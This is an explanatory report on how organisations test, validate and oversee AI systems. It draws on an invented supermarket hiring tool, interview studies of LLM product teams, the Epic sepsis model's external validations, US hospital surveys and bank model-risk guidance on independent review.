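# How organisational processes shape the testing and validation of AI systems

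## What testing and validation are, and where organisations enter

People test and validate an artificial intelligence (AI) system to find out how it behaves and whether it is fit for its intended use. A laboratory does this before it releases a chatbot, a hospital before it uses software to read X-rays, and a bank before it uses a model to decide on loans. Much of the work is technical, but organisations also choose the questions, pay for the tests, interpret the results and decide what to do next. Two organisations using the same technical methods can therefore learn very different things about the same system.

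Organisations do not have equal control over these choices. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies building the most capable general-purpose models hold the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs. Those companies therefore largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Organisations that adopt AI built by others know their own setting but rarely have the developer's information. Several of these researchers work for evaluation bodies, which stand to gain from more outside checking. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no such stake, and its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes the same split between the developer, who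 understands the model, and the user, who understands its use, with neither fully understanding both.

### The vocabulary

In an invented example, a supermarket chain received 2,000 applications last year for jobs as night-shift supervisors. It buys a program that scores and ranks applications. The chain's specification requires the program to process the 2,000 applications in ten minutes, ignore names and ages, and place in the top fifth at least 90% of the applicants whom the chain's recruiters shortlisted last year.

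Testing is running a system under chosen conditions to learn how it behaves. The chain runs last year's applications through the program, which places 279 of the 300 people recruiters had shortlisted, or 93%, in the top fifth. NIST defines a test more strictly, as determining one or more measurable characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure, so informal experimentation would not qualify.

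Evaluation is broader, covering any documented judgement, numerical or not, of how far a system meets stated criteria. An evaluation could draw on the count of 279, interviews with recruiters or a comparison with a rival product.

Verification checks a system against its specification. The program passes because it takes six minutes, its scores stay the same when the testers swap the names and ages, and its result of 93% exceeds the required 90%.

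Validation means establishing with evidence that a system is fit for a particular use in a particular setting. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces in its entry *Validation*, requires "objective evidence" about a specific intended use. Team-NB's *What is the difference between verification and validation*, written for medical devices, describes verification as checking whether the makers built the device correctly and validation as checking whether it does its intended job.

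The sorting program fails validation. The chain wants supervisors who can run a night shift and who stay, but the program reproduces the shortlist of last year's recruiters, who liked unbroken employment records. It therefore gives a lower rank to anyone who took two years out to care for a parent, including people with long experience of night work. The recruiters also have about an hour for the whole pile and open only the first forty applications, so they never read most of the top 400. The specification covered neither problem. Conversely, a rival program that takes 25 minutes fails verification, yet it may pick excellent supervisors, and the chain would not mind the wait.

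NIST notes that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the particular organisation's needs. A vendor can therefore verify a product alone but needs help to validate it.

Assurance includes communicating the results of testing and validation to others. The UK government, in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and says that developers, deployers and outside firms can all do it. If the vendor accurately tells the chain's board that the program meets its specification, that is assurance, but the board would be wrong to take it to mean that the program is fit for hiring.

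These terms have no settled definitions. NIST treats evaluation as the broadest term, with verification and validation as kinds of evaluation and testing as one method among many. In a draft specification, the joint international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) treat verification and validation as the broadest terms and put evaluation alongside testing. BSI's *Conformity assessment general principles and requirements for validation and verification bodies* applies validation to the plausibility of claims about the future and verification to the truth of claims about the past. Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* reports that different British organisations use the same assurance terms to mean different things. In August 2026, with its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking the public how to define the terms.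 A company's announcement that it has "validated" a model therefore means little until the reader knows for which use and on what evidence.

### Six steps, and the choice at each

A system passes through six steps: choosing the questions, running the tests, reviewing the results, deciding on release, watching the system in use, and withdrawing or changing it.

An organisation first has to choose who helps set the questions that testing should answer. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a case similar to the supermarket's, in which a hypothetical rail operator with 1,000 employees wants software to rank applicants for controller jobs. Its sample questions from staff and managers include whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether people over-rely on it, and whether it shifts liability onto front-line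 workers. Measuring the model's accuracy would not answer any of these. Holmes and colleagues would involve the people who decide on deployment, those who will use the findings or answer for them, and those who could gain or lose depending on the criteria. At the supermarket chain, the IT department wrote the specification by itself, and nobody in IT knew about the forty applications. Kalkar and colleagues would also have evaluators record the question, the system version, the intended use and the evidence they need before testing begins, and justify any later change, which makes it harder to choose the question after seeing the results.

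An organisation running tests has to decide who does the work, how much time and money they get, and in what setting they test. The number of situations worth testing grows much faster than any budget, so someone has to leave most of them out. The setting matters as much as the number of situations tested. Holmes and colleagues point out that tests run entirely on a computer cannot show whether hurried staff will trust whatever the program puts first, so someone has to watch staff at work. The chain ran the cheaper computer test, using old applications and no recruiters.

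The organisation must then choose who reviews the results and what that reviewer may ask for. A reviewer who sees only "93%" cannot tell that it measures agreement with last year's recruiters. Public reports on AI models often leave out important details too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

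The release decision depends on who has the authority to refuse release, and on what evidence. Some organisations have a release gate, which a system cannot pass until a named person or body agrees. At the chain, the head of recruitment decides, and their budget for next year already includes the expected savings.

Once the system is in use, the organisation chooses what to record and who reviews it. In the rail example, it is unclear whether anyone records when recruiters overrule the ranking. If nobody does, the operator cannot later find out how much its staff rely on the ranking. Causes are also easy to confuse. If the supermarket's new supervisors turn out well, the reason may be the program or the pay rise that came in the same month.

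The last step is withdrawal or change. The organisation must settle who may stop the system, on what grounds, and how the work gets done in the meantime. Stopping the system gets harder with time. The chain can go back to reading applications in the first week, but it may not be able to a year later with two fewer recruiters. A change sends the system back to the earlier steps. ISO/IEC draw the life cycle as a loop, in which re-evaluation after deployment can lead back to design.

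### What an organisational process is

An organisational process is a way of doing or deciding something that is repeated and assigned to someone. For example, whenever the vendor ships a new version, the chain's recruitment analyst reruns last year's pile, and the head of operations accepts or refuses the update.

A technical method differs from an organisational process. Swapping the names on job applications to see whether the scores change is a method, and its soundness doesn't depend on how often the analyst uses it, if at all. A written policy is a document that sets out what should happen. Culture is the shared habits and expectations that guide people where no rule does, and safety culture is the part that concerns risk. Culture affects, for instance, whether a junior recruiter who notices an odd ranking tells anyone.

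People most often confuse policy with process. Researchers who study organisations have found the same confusion about routines, which Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines*, following Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland, defines as repetitive, recognisable patterns of interdependent action by several people. In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues describe a long-standing habit of mistaking the written procedure for the routine. In one of their cases, the directors of a research lab at a Danish university worked around the university's hiring rules to get the people the lab needed, so someone who read only the rules would have misdescribed how the lab hired. In *Designing routines*, an earlier article about a failed software project, Pentland and Feldman (2008) argued that managers who design documents and tools should not expect the intended pattern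 of action to follow by itself. Written rules still shape what people do, to a degree that varies with the people and tools around them. A published testing policy is evidence of what a company intends, but evidence of its process has to come from records of who did what, and when.

Routines, review structures and incentives need separate names because one can undermine another that is sound. A routine is a sequence of actions, such as the analyst's rerun. A review structure determines who examines whose work and whose judgement prevails. Incentives are what people stand to gain or lose by how they act. The chain's analyst may rerun the pile on time, and the head of operations may read every report, but the check may still be weak because the analyst's bonus depends on filling posts quickly.

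### Five criteria for responsible testing

Testing counts as responsible when it meets five criteria.

1. It asks about the actual use and the people affected. A company might use one model both to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and in the view of Kalkar and colleagues perhaps only the screening calls for an independent evaluation. A finding about one use, or one version, does not carry over to another.

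2. Its evidence is adequate to the stakes. The considerations include how severe and how reversible the harm could be, how much the system does without a person, and whether those affected can contest a decision. Where little is at risk, the developer's own tests can be enough.

3. Someone other than the builder examines it. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores diverged by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings may explain part of that, but a reader with a single score cannot see the disagreement at all.

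4. Its result can change the decision. If the chain has already signed a three-year contract and announced the launch, a test can only produce paperwork. A practitioner writing in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

5. It continues after release. Applicants change, vendors update their software, and some systems go on learning from new data. A result describes the system and its surroundings at the time of the test.

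The second and third criteria are in tension, because one accepts that a developer's own tests are sometimes enough while the other requires someone else to examine the system. The likely resolution is that the examiner can come from inside the organisation. A colleague from another team who did not build the system may be enough for an email assistant, but the case for an outsider is much stronger for a program that decides who gets an interview. A firm with three employees will struggle to find either kind of examiner.

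### Good results from bad processes, and the reverse

The criteria describe a process, and a bad process can still end well. Suppose the chain skips every check and the head of recruitment approves the program after a sales demonstration. That year only 45 people apply for 40 posts, so the recruiters read all the applications. The ranking makes no difference, and the new supervisors are fine.

A rival chain does everything properly. It consults recruiters and past applicants, runs the program alongside human readers for three months, has an outside statistician look at the results, delays the launch until the vendor fixes the fault with career breaks, and checks the rankings every month. In spring, a job website changes its application form. The program misreads the new field for night-work experience, and sixty good candidates receive rejections before the monthly check catches the error.

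An example with invented figures shows how weakly outcome and process are connected in a single case. Suppose one program in five has a serious flaw, flawed programs always end badly and sound ones always end well, and the careful chain's checks stop three-quarters of the flawed programs and none of the sound ones. Releases by the careless chain then go well 80% of the time. Out of 100 candidate programs, the careful chain releases 85, of which 80 are sound, so its releases go well about 94% of the time. If an observer initially thinks a chain is equally likely to be either one, and then learns that one of its releases went well, the observer should put the chance that it is the careful chain at about 54%. A bad outcome is stronger evidence, and should raise the chance that it is the careless chain to about 77%. Different figures would change these results, but as long as serious flaws are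 fairly uncommon, one success is very weak evidence of how an organisation tests. An observer would need many releases or a direct look at the process to tell the two chains apart.

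## How organisations decide what to test

The scope of a test is the set of questions, measures, data and people it includes. Organisations rarely choose all of these deliberately. Much depends on who writes the plan, which measures that team already knows, and what data it can easily get.

Some of the best recent evidence on this comes from *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 people who build products on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. The products included a tool for writing up clinical conversations, a legal research assistant and voice controls for cars. Most of the interviewees used a model that another company had trained. The researchers interviewed each person for 45 to 60 minutes between February and May 2025 and coded the transcripts for recurring themes. They recruited through professional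 networks, social media and conferences, so the sample probably leans towards people who care about evaluation.

### Who writes the plan, and with what

People writing a plan often disagree about what they are measuring without noticing it. One interviewee, who works on governance at a large software company, called a meeting to sort this out and found that the designers and product managers had been talking about the user's experience while the engineers meant something else. The group settled on "groundedness", which is whether the product's answer is supported by the documents a customer has supplied. They chose it because the product managers could understand it and her colleagues objected to it least.

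Teams also inherit measures from earlier work. A data scientist in content moderation chose the F1 score because it gives managers a single number. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of flagged items that deserved flagging, and R is recall, the share of items deserving a flag that got one. A filter with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.64, as does one with those figures reversed. A manager who sees only 0.64 cannot tell whether the filter lets half the harmful posts through or whether half the posts it removes are harmless. Such choices are common even in rich companies. Van der Maden and colleagues recount an earlier survey at Microsoft in which 46.5% of respondents reported choosing metrics ad hoc.

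The available data also limit what a team can test. A team that builds on someone else's model has no test set left over from training, so it has to write its own. Some interviewees admitted to testing only the "happy path", meaning the requests a cooperative user would make. Twelve of the 19 began with what they called vibe checks, informally trying the product to see whether the answers felt right. None ran the large public benchmark suites on their finished product, and one called such benchmarks nearly useless for his purposes.

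Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a sensible adaptation to systems that answer differently each time, often to questions with no single right answer. That seems fair when a team is working out what to measure. The defence is weaker when the team is deciding whether the product is ready, because only three of the twelve could describe at all clearly what they did, and a colleague needs a clear description to repeat a check.

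Testing also leaves out some of the people a system affects. When a tiny firm showed its training chatbot to a young Black woman, she found it patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. Seventeen interviewees collected feedback from users, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but these miss people who are affected by a product without using it, such as a job applicant whom a ranking program puts in 900th place.

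### Results that lead to no action

The study's central finding is that 17 of the 19 had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. They give two main causes. One is that feedback can be valid but vague. If a chatbot is called "patronising", for example, the team still doesn't know whether to change its instructions, the length of its replies or the order of its questions. The other is that a precise score can be hard to trace to a cause, because the product combines a model, written instructions, a component that fetches documents and various settings, and one or more of these may be at fault.

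A third cause seems to be that organisations do not commit to acting on test results, and better diagnosis would not remove it. The governance researcher asked what her company would do if groundedness came out at 0.5. The best answer she got was that the team would monitor for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product. The company was collecting scores without having decided how to respond to any of them. A data scientist at another large firm said that when problems were found late in development, colleagues released the product anyway and promised to deal with them later. In his experience, nobody ever paid for the repairs.

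The same data scientist's team partly addresses this by listing the outcomes it wants to prevent, turning each into a requirement, and tying every test to a requirement, so that a failed test shows which requirement the product has broken. This works for failures that somebody anticipated, but would probably not have caught the patronising chatbot. Another interviewee measures only what he can act on. That makes his results more useful to him, but it steers testing away from faults outside his control, such as those of the underlying model.

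Seventeen people described the difficulty in loosely structured conversations. Their accounts show that the problem occurs in many kinds of firm, but don't measure how often results go unused.

### What model developers choose to report

Firms that build on a general-purpose model depend partly on what its developer chose to examine. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studied 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. It scored each one from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand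 the result. The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outsiders' evaluations 2.64.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers found the outside papers by searching for these topics, so nearly every paper covered the topic it was scored on. They counted a developer's report even if it didn't cover the topic, in which case it scored zero. The scores also measure what developers published, and a developer may test for bias without publishing the result.

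Comparing a single developer's releases over time avoids the first of these problems. Meta published detailed bias evaluations with its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but only vague mentions of them with its most recent release in the study. Across developers, reporting on environmental impact fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had already reported these things, so a lack of methods cannot fully explain the declines.

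In September 2025 the researchers also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One, at a for-profit company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This person also said the company plays down bias in the current political climate. Another called the environment a touchy subject on which companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent attention, and one interviewee explained that corporate risk managers already worry about toxic output damaging a company's reputation.

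Ten interviews, mostly from Europe and North America, cannot show how widespread these motives are. Interviewees also gave more innocent reasons, including a shortage of staff and the lack of a good way to measure some harms. Still, their accounts fit the pattern of what developers publish. Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps in what developers publish. They can test a model for bias by questioning it, but they need the developer's records to learn how much electricity training used or how much data labellers earned.

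### From a model to a place

A model test shows how the model behaves on a chosen set of inputs. A product test also covers the screens, instructions and document search around the model. Validation also covers the people, workload and records of a particular place. A system that performs well at one level may not perform well at the next.

Holmes and colleagues, who describe a rail operator that wanted software to rank job applicants, propose a procedure called context specification for getting from the first level to the last. An organisation carries it out before picking any metric. A team first gathers documents and talks to the people concerned. It sorts what they say into constructs, which are properties that nobody can observe directly, such as over-reliance on a tool. It then describes how the tool might produce each effect and lists what someone could observe if it did. The team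 records this in a short document, the Context Brief, along with the decisions the evidence must inform and what remains uncertain.

In the rail example, evidence of over-reliance would include how often recruiters overrule the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the software's summary of a candidate before the application. Holmes and colleagues suggest that language models could help by identifying topics in policies and job adverts, but they expect that informal workarounds and time pressure will usually be revealed only in conversation with staff.

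The proposal would help with the groundedness problem, because the brief has to name a decision, such as whether to go ahead after a pilot, before anyone collects a score. But the rail operator is hypothetical, and nobody has yet shown that the extra work leads to better decisions. Holmes and colleagues also acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills to run the process, that internal documents are often out of date, and that office politics may limit what people will agree to write down.

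### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital alert for sepsis illustrates how much can depend on the choice of construct. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors find it hard to recognise sepsis while it develops. Epic Systems, whose patient-records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, built a model that gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the tool did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, and no formal system tracked its performance across hospitals.

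Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic's information sheet listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used the scores it had given 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) while flagging 18% of all stays. According to the University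 of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an alert was right 12% of the time, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Epic and the Michigan team had measured different things, and Singh himself said that Epic had not miscalculated. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and hospitals bill in different ways. It dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing records and treatment orders are easy to get, but a model trained on them learns to predict what doctors have already spotted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in.

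The result depends greatly on the timing of the predictions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes later work on 77,000 adults at the same institution. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. By late in a stay, the record contains the doctors' own tests and treatments, and the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. A hospital wants to know whether the alert gives staff new information, which a figure for the whole stay cannot show.

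Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's report, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the threshold was low and would suit a rapid-response team trying to catch as many cases as possible, while a higher one would give ward staff fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

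Epic also argued that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed did get timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. So the model flagged roughly one in five of the patients who most needed an alert, and staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged stays to find each one. Some hospitals might accept that workload. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, although the reduction could have had other causes.

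In response, Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the study's set-up lacked the validation, analysis and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment. The company and its critics thus agreed that a hospital could not judge from the vendor's figures whether the alert would work there.

### What changed after 2021

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In documents that STAT obtained for *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins.

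In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on local records. It performed better than the old version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

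| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients without sepsis flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. Michigan and Oregon are both large academic hospitals that take complex patients, yet alerts in Oregon were correct twice as often. Wong and colleagues think the model does better where more patients arrive with sepsis, and worse where patients are sicker and stay longer. They also had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis encounters because those patients met the definition of sepsis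 within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and the model gives no reliable score without one.

The study began after the alerts were live, so the alerts may have influenced the antibiotic and culture orders that helped to define a case. It also did not measure whether patients did better. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version for live predictions, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

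### Why the same alert is right less often elsewhere

Arithmetic explains part of the variation between hospitals. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom an alert flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the alert does not flag. Suppose an alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

In the first hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients (20%) have the condition. The alert catches 160 of them. It also goes off for 10% of the other 800, which is 80 false alarms. So 160 of the 240 alerts, or about 67%, are correct.

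In the second hospital, 5% of patients have the condition, or 50 of every 1,000. The alert catches 40 of those 50 and goes off wrongly for 95 of the other 950, so 40 of the 135 alerts are correct, or about 30%.

In general, if p is the share of patients with the condition, the share of alerts that are right is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

Both hospitals use the same software, and a vendor could truthfully advertise 80% and 90% to both. But seven in ten alerts in the second hospital are false, so nurses there may reasonably start to ignore them.

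A hospital has to measure the model's sensitivity and specificity on its own patients, as well as its own sepsis rate. Putting the local rate into the formula can replace validation only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place, and the four health systems show that they may not. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, so based on the rate alone, its alerts should have been right less often. They were right more often, because the model raised far fewer false alarms among MetroHealth's patients.

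### Which hospitals check

Many US hospitals use predictive models without evaluating them on their own data. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had used their own health system's data to evaluate them for accuracy, and 44% had used it to evaluate them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to do these local evaluations. Paige Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy off-the-shelf products, which may not suit their patients.

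Newer figures show progress overall, but little change at independent hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a survey brief from ONC, the US government's health technology office, reports that the share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The share that had checked for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Among members of multi-hospital systems, the share rose from 66% to 76% for accuracy and from 46% to 62% for bias. Among independent hospitals, the shares were almost unchanged, at 41% for accuracy and 31% for bias in 2024, so the gap widened. Government-owned hospitals and critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were also behind.

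These numbers probably overstate how well hospitals evaluate their models. One person answers for each hospital, usually the chief information officer, and the questionnaire has no question about how thorough an evaluation was. Only about half of the hospitals replied, although ONC weighted the answers to allow for that. In 2024, 15% of hospitals using these models did not know whether anyone had checked them for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had checked them for bias.

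The amount of AI software that hospitals have to check is growing. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that the share of US hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. In 2025, hospitals used it mostly to write up consultations. The survey measured adoption, not local checking of the software.

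### The cost for small organisations

A small hospital could object that it has no data scientists, little money and too few patients for a proper study, so requiring local validation would in practice stop it from using tools that larger hospitals already have. The survey figures suggest that this difficulty is real. The objection is strongest for full studies like the Michigan one and much weaker for a basic check.

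Suppose a small hospital runs the alert for some months without showing it to staff, and records when it would have gone off. A nurse then reads the charts of 100 flagged patients, which takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each. If 30 of the alerts were right, the true share of correct alerts is probably between about 21% and 40%. That range is wide, but it is enough to rule out 67% and to estimate how much staff time the alert would take. The nurse also needs to look at some confirmed cases, because the flagged charts don't include patients the alert missed. If the alert went off in time for 24 of 30 cases, its sensitivity is probably between 63% and 90%.

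Such a check is far too small to test for bias, since a hospital with 30 cases might have only four from a particular ethnic group. To test for bias, small hospitals would have to pool their records or get help. Nong and colleagues call for public programmes that offer technical support and tools, and multi-hospital systems already show that one team can serve many sites. Vendors could also build the silent trial into their software. Borrowing another hospital's results is cheaper still, but the difference between Michigan and Oregon shows how risky that can be even when two hospitals look alike.

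A program that predicts which patients will miss an appointment may need much less testing, perhaps only the vendor's figures and someone to watch for complaints. A sepsis alert, however, can draw staff away from other patients or give false reassurance when it doesn't go off. A hospital that can't spare 25 hours to check the alert may also struggle to find time to respond to its false alarms.

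## Independence of the people who check

The University of Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis alert did not work for Epic, so Epic could not cut their pay or block their promotion. They had their own hospital's records, and they knew enough medicine and statistics to question how Epic had defined sepsis. Many reviewers lack at least one of these advantages, because they work for the organisation whose system they are checking or see only what its developers send them.

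### Four parts of independence

Reviewers are independent to the extent that they don't share the developers' reporting line, rewards or sources of information. Competence matters too, because a reviewer who can't do the analysis has to take the developers' word for it. A reviewer can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which small firms will fail to repay a loan. The developers trained it only on firms that had traded for at least two years, and it is badly wrong about younger ones. Four people look at the model before the bank uses it:

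- A validator reports to the chief risk officer and not to the head of lending, who commissioned the model. But her bonus grows with the amount the bank lends.
- An outside consultant charges a fixed fee and has no boss at the bank. He works from a twelve-page summary by the developers, who didn't mention the missing firms.
- A lawyer on a fixed salary reports to the board and can open every file, but she can't read the code or judge the statistics.
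- A programmer in the developers' department, who did not work on the model, has the skill and the data to find the gap in an afternoon. The head of lending decides whether he gets promoted.

The programmer is the most likely to find the problem and perhaps the least likely to report it. The remedies also differ. The consultant needs the data, so giving him a different boss would achieve nothing. The validator needs a different bonus.

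### Does separation improve testing?

The argument for separating checkers from builders assumes that builders have motives and blind spots that favour passing a system, that separate reviewers do not share them, and that these reviewers know enough to find the faults. If all three assumptions are true, separation should improve testing, provided that somebody acts on the reviewers' findings.

Builders are likely to lean towards passing their own work, because a team that finds a serious fault in its model has to explain it, fix it and probably miss a deadline. In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), described a similar bias among model users, warning that they are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage.

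People can have blind spots without any bad motive. Even an honest test of the sepsis alert would have missed its weakness if the testers had used Epic's own definition of sepsis. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that developers build in assumptions they may not know they hold.

Builders do have some reason to look for faults, because a failure can damage their reputation and leave them with the repairs. This incentive works best when the consequences of a failure reach them quickly. It didn't stop staff at the large firm described earlier from releasing products with known problems and promising to fix them later.

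Separate reviewers may not be free of the builders' biases. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2015 critique by Arndorfer and Minto, who concluded that risk staff at banks were often too close to the people making profits and came to share their attitude to risk. Even without any pressure, reviewers can miss the same things as builders because they took the same courses and use the same test data.

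A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two reviewers each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Now suppose that one flaw in ten falls into a blind spot they share, perhaps because both test only on established firms. Both miss all of those. For each reviewer still to miss 20% overall, each must miss one in nine of the remaining flaws, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that both miss a flaw is then

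0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11.

So about 11% of flaws get past both reviewers, nearly three times as many as before, although each reviewer is just as good. Adding a third reviewer with the same blind spot only reduces this to about 10%. Replacing the second reviewer with a weaker one who misses half of all flaws would be slightly better, as long as their misses are independent of the first reviewer's, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of flaws would then get past both. These numbers are invented, and shared blind spots are hard to measure, but an organisation could roughly estimate its own by planting known faults in a system and recording who misses which.

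Separate reviewers also may not know enough. Arndorfer and Minto found that risk staff often lacked the skills to challenge the business. Schuett, citing research by Zhivitskaya, adds that such staff may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. People who understand a system well, though, have usually built it or something like it, and may have picked up the builders' assumptions. As a compromise, the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that developers could do some of the validation themselves, as long as an independent person critically reviewed that work and carried out further checks.

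Separation can also make builders careless, because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Suppose builders miss 20% of flaws when they check alone. Adding an equally good, fully independent reviewer cuts the share that gets through to 4%. If the builders then relax and miss 40%, the share rises to 8%, which is still far better than 20%. The benefit disappears only if the builders stop checking altogether. Carelessness therefore seems a weaker objection to separation than shared blind spots, though an organisation could suffer from both.

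### How US banks check their models

Banks have one of the most detailed procedures for separating the people who build models from those who check them. The 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7, covered any quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates, such as the loan model above. Its main principle was effective challenge, or "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can get a model changed. Reviewers need incentives, competence and influence to do this. Their incentives are stronger when they are separate from development and when their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. Their influence comes from formal authority, rank and senior managers' support.

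The procedure begins with an inventory, in which a named person or unit lists every model that the bank uses, is developing or has recently retired. The inventory records what each model is for, any limits on its use, who is responsible for it, and when someone last validated it. A model missing from the inventory could easily go unchecked.

Before a model is first used, validators examine its design and data, change the inputs slightly to see whether the predictions jump, and compare its forecasts with real results from a period the developers did not use. At the invented bank, validators who look at the training data should notice that young firms are missing. The bank would then have to fix the model, restrict it to older firms or reject it. If a bank can't validate a model properly, for example because it has too little data, it should tell senior managers and users, and limit the risk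 in other ways.

Effective challenge applies at every stage. Validators need explicit authority to question developers and escalate their findings, and risk-control staff need authority to restrict a model's use.

Monitoring starts when the model goes live. The bank reviews each model at least once a year and validates any major change. It also records how often staff override the model and what happens when they do. If loan officers frequently reject the model's predictions, or consistently do better when they reject them, the model probably needs revision.

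Internal auditors then check that everyone else has done their job, and report to the board. They look at whether the inventory is complete, whether validations happened on time, and whether the validators had good reasons to report problems. They do not repeat the validation, and any auditor who helped with it should not assess the system as a whole.

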